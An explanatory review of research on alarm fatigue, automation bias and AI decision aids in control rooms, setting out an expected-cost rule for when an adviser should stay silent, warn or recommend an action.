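In air traffic control, a conflict alert warns controllers that two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities and classed 47% of the alerts as false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, or more aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

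Hospital evidence is less clear. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports a video study in which alarms in the previous two hours that needed no action did not affect how quickly nurses responded. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 minutes for others. But nurses with at least a year's experience took 8.8 minutes, against 4.4 for newer ones. The experienced nurses could be better at judging which alarms can wait, or years of useless alarms could have slowed their response. In HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, the researchers suggest that long-term exposure may matter more than the past few hours.

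The clearest sign of harm comes from AI that spots growths during colonoscopy. Springer Nature Communities' *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* summarises a comparison of two such systems in more than 3,000 patients. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 44.3% of patients without AI, and in 50.4% with a system that had a false-positive rate of 0.6%. With the other system, which had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, the figure was 43.4%, no better than without AI. The researchers blame alarm fatigue, and they may well be right. But the systems could have differed in other ways, and the detection rates don't show whether doctors were ignoring the alerts.

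The air traffic result conflicts less with the laboratory findings than it first appears to. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, people still responded quickly when 39% of warnings were right and clearly slowed down at 25%. Just over half of the controllers' conflict alerts were true, well above both rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a far worse system in one West African airspace, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts were false. The five-facility study doesn't show how controllers respond to a system like that.

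Controllers can also see the aircraft on radar, so they resemble the students who could check. A controller who turns an aircraft before the alert can't respond to it late, even if that controller no longer believes the alerts. The data could therefore hide some loss of compliance, and the comparison covers only five facilities.

For a control-room adviser, operators' ability to check a warning probably matters most. A grid operator can confirm within seconds that a line is already overloaded. But when an adviser warns of a problem while every reading is still in range, the ordinary screens may show nothing to confirm it. Those operators are closer to Manzey's first group of students than to air traffic controllers. The adviser should therefore send its evidence with the warning, such as the simulated load on line B after line A trips.

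Hardly any of this research involved people who run utilities or process plants. The experiments on compliance and probability matching mostly used students, some of whom played chemical-plant operators, and the field studies come from aviation and medicine. Recent work has not filled the gap. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) reviewed research on AI advisers and examined 25 studies closely. Four concerned electric power and four concerned nuclear plants. Only 11 of the 25 involved users in the assessment, and researchers seldom measured trust rigorously. Utilities can reasonably plan for the cry-wolf effect, but nobody can yet give a positive predictive value below which their operators will stop responding.

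### Correct warnings that operators don't need

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route control were nuisances, compared with the 47% that Wickens and colleagues classed as false. The 62% estimate drew on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so the two figures don't quite measure the same thing. In work on hospital alarms, Bonafide (2015) avoided the words "true" and "false" because studies use them differently.

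A correct warning about a problem the operator is already handling gives no reason to doubt the detector, unlike a false warning. If an air traffic controller has already turned an aircraft when the alert arrives, the alert at least confirms the decision. A utility that counts both kinds of warning as errors may raise the alert threshold and miss more real problems, when it only needed to supply the decision aid with data on what the operator had already done.

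Operators who still trust an alarm system can misread a real fault because they already have another explanation for the alarm. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, observed six operators for 18 hours in a London control room for railway electricity. The operators there use SCADA to switch circuits remotely, much as grid operators do. Half of the 22 alarms recorded came from planned work such as maintenance and testing. Operators usually accepted these without consulting other sources, because they already knew about the work. But they also described real faults that they had at first attributed to engineering work in the same area.

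Alarms came little more than once an hour, so overload can't explain this either. An adviser linked to the maintenance schedule could help by comparing each alarm with those the planned work should produce. If a crew has isolated one circuit and a breaker opens on another, the warning should state that the breaker is not part of the job.

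## Why operators follow wrong recommendations

A recommendation lets an operator act on a problem without first understanding it. If a decision aid warns that pressure is falling in the north district, the operator still has to work out where the pipe has burst and which valve to close. If it recommends closing valve 12, the operator can skip that work. This saves several minutes when the advice is right, but an operator who follows wrong advice may cut off supply to a hospital while water keeps pouring from the burst pipe.

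Automation bias takes two forms. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, and an *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no sign of trouble, as when an operator lets a tank run dry because no warning came. Both often start with *complacency*, which means checking a machine too little because it is normally right.

### How advice replaces checking

Operators stop checking recommendations that are almost always right, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore warnings because most are wrong. Suppose an operator receives five recommendations a shift, 98% of them are right, and a proper check takes three minutes. On average, the operator will receive one wrong recommendation every ten shifts and will spend two and a half hours on checks to catch it. That time is well spent if the mistake would have shut down a refinery. But the other 49 checks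 make no difference to how the plant behaves, so the operator comes to see checking as a waste of time. At 99.8% accuracy, a wrong recommendation comes only once in a hundred shifts, so the operator is even more likely to reach that conclusion.

NERC has described how grid operators could drift from verifying recommendations to approving them without checking. The log would not show the change, because it records an approval either way.

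The checks that operators still make also tend to get worse. Operators who see a proposed action on the screen naturally look for readings that fit it. Falling pressure fits a burst on either side of valve 12, so it doesn't show which side the burst is on. The flow beyond the valve would, but an operator will only check it after seriously considering that the advice might be wrong. Operators who approve remedies all year also get little practice devising them, so they think of fewer alternatives and take longer over each check.

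Professional experience only partly protects people from following wrong recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas a grid operator may have to run a simulation to get comparable evidence about a switching action.

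### The formaldehyde plant experiments

The closest evidence from process control comes from a simulated plant that makes 10,000 kg of formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. It has six sections and 80 alarms, some of them deliberate nuisances. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the full design. They divided 92 volunteers into four groups:

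- paper procedures, with alarms in no order of priority
- paper procedures, with alarms colour-coded by priority
- procedures on a screen, with colour-coded alarms
- the same screen and alarms, plus an AI aid

Everyone faced three faults, each harder than the last. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow a pump in the meantime so that the pressure doesn't drop too far. In the third, temperature control fails and can't be repaired from the control room. The operator has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the equipment, and keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done.

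The AI aid combines two methods. An *influence diagram* is a map of causes and effects that also includes the possible decisions and the cost of each outcome. From the current readings, the software estimates the probability of each possible state of the plant, and then gives every action a an expected value:

expected value of an action = sum over the states of (probability of the state × value of the action in that state)

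In an invented example, the readings suggest a 90% chance that the controller has failed and a 10% chance that the nitrogen supply has. Taking manual control costs nothing if the controller has failed but $100,000 if the nitrogen supply has, so its expected cost is $10,000. Switching to the backup costs $20,000 either way. The aid would therefore recommend manual control, which is the right choice given the odds. But it will be the wrong remedy one time in ten, and an operator who sees only the recommendation has no reason to expect that.

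The real diagram covers the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. It can only recommend ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), therefore picks an exact value, in this case 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the operator sees the range instead. The operator also sees the suspected fault and its possible consequences.

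*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared 23 people who had the screen procedures with 25 who also had the AI aid. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and none of the results come from a working control-room crew. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Fault | First action, no AI | First action, AI | Correct adjustment, no AI | Correct adjustment, AI |
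|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The AI group took its first action nearly three minutes sooner on the pressure fault and more than three minutes sooner on the nitrogen fault. Both differences are statistically clear, as is the faster adjustment on the nitrogen fault. The other three differences could be due to chance. So the aid helped least with the hardest fault, where help would have been most valuable. The first action is also typically the step the aid recommends, such as switching a valve to manual, so a fast time shows that people carried out the advice quickly, not that they understood the fault.

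The paper reports, on thin evidence, that the aid lowered workload. Total scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the groups, and only one of its six parts, frustration, was clearly lower with the AI. In a follow-up with 41 participants, pupils were smaller in the AI group during critical alarms, at about 3.3 mm compared with 3.5 to 3.6 mm. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a sign of lower mental load, but pupils also respond to brightness, and the AI group was probably looking at a different part of the display. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

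The results for situation awareness are more worrying. A questionnaire after each fault showed no difference between the groups. On questions asked during the fault, the AI group scored significantly lower overall, particularly on monitoring the plant and intervening, though not on planning. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the aid, while those who worked through the procedures were slower but learned more about what was happening.

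Later analyses of the same experiment partly support this. Abbas et al. tracked participants' eyes and found that the AI group looked mainly at the AI's suggestions rather than at the procedure. The group also opened fewer of the detailed plant diagrams. But people who kept closer to the AI's recommended values had higher awareness scores than those who strayed from them, the opposite of what one would expect if following the advice reduced awareness. Perhaps the more capable students both understood the plant better and saw that the advice was good. The analysis looked at dozens of correlations in a small sample, so it can't settle whether following the advice reduces awareness.

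It is also unclear whether the aid made the plant safer. Outcomes such as shutdowns and overheating were nearly the same in both groups. The preprint *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group without AI did better on a broader score for "overall performance", but the journal version (Abbas et al.) reports that the AI group did. Both describe the score in the same words. The timings are a more reliable basis for conclusions than this score.

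These experiments also did not measure errors of commission. The researchers treated the AI's recommended values as the best available, so participants who followed them blindly did well. Measuring how many would have followed bad advice requires trials with deliberately wrong recommendations. The aid did sometimes start with a wrong diagnosis. On the nitrogen fault, it first identified a faulty control valve and corrected itself after ten seconds. On the temperature fault, its first remedy didn't work. An operator who acts within ten seconds and then looks elsewhere could miss such a correction, so a revised recommendation needs to be at least as noticeable as the original.

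### What happens when the aid fails

Older research compared how well people performed while a machine was helping them and after it stopped. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two *degrees of automation*. A task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at one stage or also takes on a later stage.

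The analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the measure tended to rise with more automation, and a negative value means it tended to fall, which is a benefit in the case of workload.

| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
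| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by users | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was therefore associated with better routine work and worse recovery from a breakdown. The situation awareness figure combines five studies in which awareness fell, four in which it didn't change and two in which it rose.

The most relevant finding for a decision aid concerns the step from analysing information to choosing an action, roughly the step from a warning to a recommendation. In the six experiments that spanned this step, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. However, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from members of the team that did the meta-analysis. The finding is a good reason to be careful with recommendations, but it is a weak basis for predicting how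 much harm they will do.

Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. Their objection is strong here because most of the 18 experiments tested students on simplified tasks. But it weakens precise forecasts more than the general pattern, which also has a plausible explanation: people who choose actions themselves stay in practice.

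A breakdown is also easier to notice than bad advice. An operator facing a blank screen knows that the aid has stopped working. A wrong recommendation looks just like a right one, so the operator has to discover the error before recovering from it.

### Ignoring good advice

Operators can also reject advice they should have taken. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone is right 80% of the time. If the operator overrules the adviser at random in half of all cases, the pair is right 87.5% of the time. Overruling therefore adds 7.5 mistakes per 100 decisions, more than the five the operator would make by always following the adviser.

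Newer research suggests that losses like this are common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions. On average, adding people made the results worse when the AI alone was better than the people alone, while the combination did best when the people were better. Few of these tasks resembled control-room work, and in most of them participants faced no real consequences for their decisions. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that adding a human check to a good model always improves the results.

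The same failure occurred in the formaldehyde plant experiment. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the written procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Several didn't notice at first that the AI had made a suggestion.

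Much of this had little to do with trust in AI. The aid's short list of steps and the longer procedure led to the same result, but the screen didn't show this. Linking each recommendation to the matching step in the procedure would remove much of the apparent conflict. Participants also abandoned correct actions because they couldn't tell whether those actions were working. The procedures sometimes omitted how long to wait for an effect, and under time pressure people were tempted to try something else. A recommendation could include the expected wait, such as "Set nitrogen to 5.6; pressure should start rising within two minutes."

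Participants ignored good human advice too. During the temperature fault, the supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none of them did while other alarms were going off. A decision aid that gives good advice during an alarm flood risks being ignored in the same way.

Amazu and colleagues saw some participants who used the aid skip crucial steps and fail to fix the fault. A log that records only whether the operator accepted a recommendation would count these cases as compliance. To catch them, the utility needs to compare the recommended steps with what the operator did.

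### Which remedies work

Any remedy for following bad advice may also make operators reject good advice. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations are right. After a course on the dangers of AI, an operator corrects three of the five wrong ones but replaces ten of the right ones with something worse. The number of correct actions falls from 95 to 88. A utility that measured only the errors caught would call the course a success. It should also count the good recommendations rejected, weight both kinds of mistake by their consequences, and include the time the remedy takes.

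**Training on the adviser's errors.** Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 people an aid for diagnosing faults in a process-control simulation. Those who met rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses significantly more than the others did, though still not completely. The people who followed wrong advice tended to be those who checked least. Such training is probably the best remedy to start with, because most of the work happens outside live operation, although the extra checks still take time during a fault. The failures in training should resemble the adviser's real ones. If a third of the training cases contain an error and only 2% of live recommendations do, operators may learn to distrust good advice. The habit of checking will probably fade if they go a year without meeting an error, so the training needs repeating.

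In studies, explaining the reasons for AI advice has helped people judge it only a little. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no AI, but no better than with the advice alone. An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, and reading it takes time. At the plant, Abbas et al. found that participants who rated the aid as easier to understand also had higher situation awareness, but they may simply have known more about the process.

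Explanations help when they make the AI's advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often when the explanation substantially reduced the effort of checking a hard maze. In a control room, "the model detected an abnormal pressure pattern" gives the operator nothing to check. A more useful explanation is "flow beyond valve 12 is zero, so the burst must be upstream", because the operator can confirm the flow reading in five seconds.

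*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. In the study, 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals. The three designs made people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, ask for the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, which matters in a control room, where operators can find ways around a tool that annoys them.

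Forming a complete plan before seeing any advice takes operators time, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on the problem. At the formaldehyde plant, people without AI took about four and a half minutes to reach their first action on the pressure fault, so operators who had to plan first could lose most of the three minutes that the aid saved. That delay is not worth it when a shutdown is ten minutes away, but it hardly matters when a tank holds eight hours of water, and planning first keeps operators in practice. For faults in between, an operator might name only the suspected cause before seeing the recommendation. This would take seconds and expose any disagreement, but researchers would need to test whether it is enough. Showing several options, as GridOptions does, is another way to make operators compare before they approve.

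Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which operators use the aid when time is too short for the normal procedures and are encouraged to work through the procedures when it isn't. This protects skill and awareness in ordinary work, but operators would depend on the aid when they have the least time to catch its mistakes. Engineers should therefore test its recommendations for fast-moving faults most thoroughly. If the recommendations for one of these faults aren't reliable enough to follow unchecked, engineers should set the aid to only warn about that fault.

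## A rule for choosing between silence, a warning and a recommendation

A needless warning takes some of an operator's attention, a missed problem can shut a refinery for days, and a wrong recommendation can do more damage than silence. Designers can weigh these outcomes only if they put them on one scale, which expected costs provide. The formaldehyde plant's AI aid used expected costs to compare actions. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, began using them in the early 1990s to decide what software should show people and when it should interrupt them.

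### When a warning is worth sending

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, weigh the value of telling a computer user something now against the expected cost of the interruption. The software sends an alert when the value is greater. In a control room, the same calculation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that there is a real problem
- L, the loss if nobody averts it
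- h, the operator's chance of averting it without a warning
- w, the operator's chance of averting it with a warning
- a, the cost of the attention that the warning takes

If the adviser stays silent, the expected loss is p(1 − h)L. If it warns, the expected loss is p(1 − w)L, plus the attention cost a. The warning is therefore the cheaper option when

p(w − h)L > a

Suppose a burst main has L = 1,000, h = 0.6, w = 0.9 and a = 3, in arbitrary units because only the ratio of a to L matters. A warning about a real burst saves (0.9 − 0.6) × 1,000 = 300 units on average, so the adviser should warn whenever p exceeds 3/300, or 1%, even if the warning has a 98% chance of being wrong.

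An interruption does more harm in a busy period. If *a* rises to 15 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 5%. Warnings from the detector described earlier, which were right 4.5% of the time, would be worth showing on a quiet night but not during an alarm flood.

The difference between w and h matters as much as the size of the loss. If operators can already see the burst on their screens, h might be 0.88. A warning then saves only 20 units, and the threshold rises to 15%. If an adviser used only p and L, many of its warnings would be about problems operators were already handling.

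A system that warns only when a problem is more likely than not can miss most problems, which is a reason to consider a threshold of 1%, even though it may seem very low. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated a system that knew every earthquake's size and location perfectly. The shaking at a given place still varied around the forecast by about a factor of two. When the system sent an alert only if it expected shaking above a damaging level, 20% of the acceleration of gravity, 63% of the outcomes were misses and only 25% were correct alerts, excluding the cases where it correctly stayed silent.

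The misses came from the huge number of earthquakes that looked slightly too weak to matter, a few of which shook harder than expected. Users who could tolerate false alerts did best by setting alerts to trigger at much lower levels of expected shaking. A plant also has far more moments that look probably safe than dangerous, so a 50% threshold would miss many of its problems too.

### When to add a recommendation

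Whether it is worth adding a proposed action to a warning depends on five more quantities:

- r, the chance that the proposed action is right
- g, the gain over a bare warning if the action is right
- b, the chance that the operator follows the proposal if it is wrong
- D, the harm that the wrong action does
- c, the extra attention that the proposal takes

The adviser should add the recommendation when

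r·g > (1 − r)·b·D + c

If g = 100, b = 0.3, D = 200 and c = 2, r must exceed 62/160, or about 39%. The gain g would be 100, for example, if a proposal raised the operator's chance of averting the loss of 1,000 from 0.9 to 1.

The result depends heavily on how often operators follow bad advice and on how much harm it does:

| Assumptions | r must exceed |
|---|---|
| b = 0.3, D = 200 | 39% |
| Operators follow more wrong proposals (b = 0.8) | 62% |
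| A wrong action does more harm (D = 2,000) | 86% |
| Both | 94% |

Automation bias makes b hard to estimate, because operators check the adviser's recommendations less as it gets better. Even very accurate advice can fail the test when a mistake would be catastrophic. Suppose 98% of recommendations are right and operators follow all of them. If a wrong action costs 5,000, the expected gain is 98 and the expected cost is 102, so the adviser should only warn.

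An action is also wrong if there is no problem to solve, so r can't be higher than p. If there is a 60% chance of a burst, and an 80% chance that valve 12 is the right valve if the pipe has burst, r is 48%, which is high enough for a recommendation. If the chance that it is the right valve is only 60%, r is 36% and the operator should get a bare warning. With the original numbers, the adviser stays silent when p is below 1%, gives at most a warning when p is between 1% and 39%, and recommends an action when p is above 39% if the remedy is likely enough to be right.

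This order has one exception. An operator who has already noticed the burst gains nothing from a warning, but may still not know which valve to close. With r at 90%, the proposal adds 90 − 6 − 2 = 82 units, far more than the 3 units of attention the message takes. The adviser should therefore compare the totals for silence, a warning and a recommendation, and not rule out the recommendation because a warning alone would not be worth sending.

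Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* uses two thresholds in a similar way. LookOut, an assistant that reads email and helps with appointments, estimates the probability that the user wants to schedule a meeting. It does nothing when the probability is low, asks the user when it is moderate, and opens the calendar when it is high. Both thresholds apply to the same probability, whereas a control-room adviser needs one probability for the problem and another for the remedy.

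A closer precedent is Vista-II, which went into service at NASA's Mission Control in 1993 to monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes how the system listed possible faults by likelihood and possible actions by expected value when the probability of a fault passed a small threshold. Its model included sensor failures, so it could attribute an odd reading to a broken sensor instead of the engine. Continuing to fire a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, and shutting an engine down too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

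Horvitz and Barry's newer method for deciding what to display also accounts for how long people need to read it. In their calculation, extra information has no value if it doesn't change the best action, and it can do harm if reading it delays that action.

### Experiments with selective advice

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) finds that, in theory, an adviser does best by always giving advice if people judge the advice perfectly and can weigh it without any time or effort. The rule above agrees, because when a, b and c are all zero, every message that might help is worth sending. In simulations where people judged advice imperfectly, selective advice did better.

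*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online participants, who predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In one group, the software took each participant's first estimate into account and showed its own only when its own was likely to be more accurate, which happened in 37% of cases. This group scored 0.781 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Participants who always saw the software's estimate after making their own scored 0.770, and those who never saw it scored 0.719.

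The gain over constant advice was small, and participants missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms. They missed 51% with selective advice, compared with 42% with constant advice and 36% with none. Noti and Chen had trained the software to give advice whenever its estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's, regardless of which kind of error this prevented. A control-room adviser trained this way could improve operators' average accuracy and still lead them to miss more bursts. Its training needs to weigh misses and false warnings by the actual harm each causes.

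Uncertainty is also a poor guide to when advice will help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Should I stay or should I show?* that, when software can show its advice only a limited number of times, the best policy is to show it where it most reduces the person's expected error, and never where it would increase that error. They then tested this on recorded decisions about whether emails were fraudulent. People were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice selectively, on at most 30% of emails, raised accuracy to 81%. A simpler policy, which showed advice on the emails where the software's uncertainty was highest, never did better than giving no advice.

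Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy live with 545 participants. In an image-labelling task, people were right 80% of the time when the software decided when to help and 77% when they decided when to ask for help. There was no significant difference in a task with emails, where participants followed 85% of the advice that came unrequested and 96% of the advice they had requested. Operators may also respond better to answers they have requested, so utilities should measure w with unrequested messages.

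### Waiting for a better forecast

The same rule can show whether to warn now or wait for more data. Waiting shortens the *lead time*, the time between the warning and the event.

Suppose p is 2%, and a reading due in ten minutes has a one-in-five chance of raising it to 10% and will otherwise rule the problem out. Warning now is worth 0.02 × 300 − 3 = 3 units. The value of waiting depends on how much the delay reduces the operator's chance of averting the loss:

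- A tank that holds eight hours of water leaves w at 0.9. Waiting is worth 0.2 × (0.1 × 300 − 3) = 5.4 units, so the adviser should wait.
- In a vessel that is filling fast, w might fall to 0.7. Waiting is then worth only 0.2 × (0.1 × 100 − 3) = 1.4 units, so the adviser should warn now.

To use this method, engineers have to estimate how quickly w falls. Horvitz and Barry made this kind of estimate for the Shuttle by asking an expert how the probability of damaging or destroying an engine would rise if the engine kept firing during a propellant failure. A process engineer could draw a similar curve for each major fault in a refinery.

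Horvitz and colleagues also consider when the user would have looked anyway. If an operator checks a district's pressure every five minutes, a warning about that pressure can save at most five minutes. A warning about a pump that nobody checks until the end of the shift will be worth much more.

Combining messages can make weak ones worth sending. If three warnings are worth 2 units each and each would take 3 units of attention, none is worth sending alone, but a single message containing all three might take 4 units and be worth 6. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the values overstates the total when the messages overlap. For example, three forecasts of low pressure caused by the same burst are worth little more than one.

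### When a warning goes unanswered

If a user ignores LookOut's offer of help, the animated assistant waits a while, gestures apologetically and disappears. That is fine when the offer is to schedule an appointment, but a control-room aid can't withdraw a warning about a filling vessel because the operator is on the phone and hasn't responded.

An unanswered warning may mean that the operator is already acting, disagrees with the warning or never saw it. The adviser can often detect the first from plant data, since a feed valve that has just closed shows that someone has responded. A one-key reply such as "seen, waiting" would let the operator signal the second. If there is neither a plant change nor a reply, the adviser can apply the warning rule again, multiplying the benefit by the chance that the operator missed the message. With p at 10% and a 30% chance that the warning went unseen,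 a repeat has an expected benefit of 0.1 × 0.3 × 300 = 9 units. That justifies a repeat when interrupting the operator does 3 units of harm, but not when the operator is busy and the harm is 15. It may then be better to tell a supervisor, if interrupting them does only 3 units of harm.

Engineers can time these steps by counting back from the event. Suppose a vessel will reach its shutdown level in ten minutes, cutting the feed takes two minutes, and a supervisor needs three minutes to understand the situation. The adviser then has to contact the supervisor within five minutes. It might repeat the warning after two minutes with the latest level and raise its priority after four.

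A warning's priority should rise because time is running out, not merely because nobody has replied. Otherwise the high-priority list will fill with warnings that operators had good reason to ignore. A utility should also test the intervals between repeated warnings in a simulator, since a repeat that comes too early interrupts the operator who is fixing the problem.

### Estimating how busy the operator is

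The attention cost depends on what the operator is doing, which the adviser can't observe directly. Horvitz and colleagues estimate the probability of each state and average the costs, weighted by those probabilities. Their office software uses clues such as the user's calendar, typing and the sound in the room. If a control-room adviser estimates a 25% chance that an operator is busy, the average cost is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 15 = 6 units, and the warning threshold is 2%.

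Control systems already record much of what operators do. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used such records from the simulated formaldehyde plant to predict whether participants would handle a fault successfully. The data included the number of alarms, how many of them participants acknowledged, which displays they opened and how fast they responded. The better of the two main models was right in 89.5% of cases and identified 77.8% of the failures.

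Those figures somewhat overstate how well the model predicts. About 72% of the cases were successes, so a program could match that accuracy by always predicting success. By the model's own estimates, people nearly always succeeded with the easiest fault and usually failed with the hardest, so knowing only which fault had occurred would be enough to predict about 82% of the outcomes, though a live adviser might not know the fault. Amazu and colleagues also totalled their measures over whole scenarios, so some of the evidence was available too late to be useful.

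The time participants took to make their first move didn't help predict whether they would succeed. Speed alone is therefore weak evidence that an AI aid prevents failures, even though faster first actions were among the clearest benefits of the plant's aid.

The number of alarms and the type of fault were the two best predictors of failure. An operator in an alarm flood is harder to interrupt but also less likely to notice a new problem alone, so an adviser should not necessarily say less when operators are busy. If a rises to 15 while h falls to 0.3 and w to 0.8, a warning about a real problem saves 500 units and the threshold is 3% rather than 5%. If overload also makes the operator less likely to respond to warnings, with h at 0.4 and w at 0.5, the threshold is 15%. Horvitz makes the same point about office software, where deep concentration on another task raises the threshold for acting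 but being rushed can lower it.

Two settings, quiet and busy, are probably enough until better measurements exist. The adviser could switch between them according to the number of active alarms, and operators should be able to see and change the setting. A more detailed estimate of an operator's mental state would be hard to check, and an adviser that relied on it could withhold a warning for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

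### Losses that nobody can estimate

L is least certain when it is largest. A water company can look up what its last 50 burst mains cost, but a refinery that has never had a major explosion has no such record.

Leaving L out of the calculation doesn't solve this, because every threshold implies a value for it. Horvitz points out that designers who set a threshold directly still make unstated assumptions about how bad each outcome would be. With a = 3 and w − h = 0.3, a threshold of 5% implies a loss of 200 units. An engineer who estimates the loss at 1,000 units can see that this threshold is too high.

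A rough range for the loss is often good enough. If the loss could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 units, the threshold for a warning lies between 1% and 0.01%. A 2% chance of a problem is above that whole range, so it calls for a warning. Whether to warn is unclear at 0.1%, which falls within the range, and few forecasts are accurate enough at such low probabilities for a more precise calculation to help.

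For the worst events, a utility should instead list in advance the alarms that the adviser may never hide, delay or move down the screen. Toxic gas and a vessel close to its shutdown level are obvious candidates. The formula would give nearly the same result, since the threshold approaches zero as the loss grows, but a fixed rule still works when the adviser's estimate of p is badly wrong. The list has to be short, because if every department adds its own alarms, operators will again have to read hundreds of "critical" messages during a flood.

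### The lasting cost of a false warning

The basic rule treats each warning as a separate decision, but false warnings can reduce compliance with later ones. A designer can add this damage to the price of a false warning. If k is the future cost of each one, the adviser should warn when

p(w − h)L > a + (1 − p)k

Suppose one false warning lowers w by 0.001 for each of the next five real problems. If L is 1,000, k is 5 units, and the quiet-period threshold rises from 1% to about 2.6%. An adviser that ignored this effect would send too many warnings, even though each one looked worthwhile by itself.

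Nobody has a reliable value of k for control rooms. Noti and Chen's experiment suggests that the frequency of advice matters. Participants who always received advice accepted it 31% of the time, compared with 68% for those who received it only occasionally, even though the software picked their cases at random. Acceptance rose only slightly, to 74%, when the cases were well chosen. A utility could estimate k by tracking how its own operators respond after a run of false warnings. It should keep k modest where operators can quickly check a warning, since the cry-wolf effect is weaker there.

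### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem, *learning to defer*, in which an AI system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person. They train the system to give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to get it right.

Whether the AI should decide a case itself is a different question from whether it should advise the operator. If the AI is right 95% of the time on some type of fault and the operator 94%, a system trained to defer to the operator when the operator is more accurate would decide the case itself. But an AI that only advises should usually stay silent, because its message could improve the operator's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

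The field has also tended to assume that people perform equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their software counts the cases a person has handled and takes over more of the work as the person tires. In one of their examples, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then falls towards 70%. The software beat earlier methods, but the tired people were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real operators follow such a curve. An adviser also can't take over from a tired operator, so it can only warn earlier or tell a second person.

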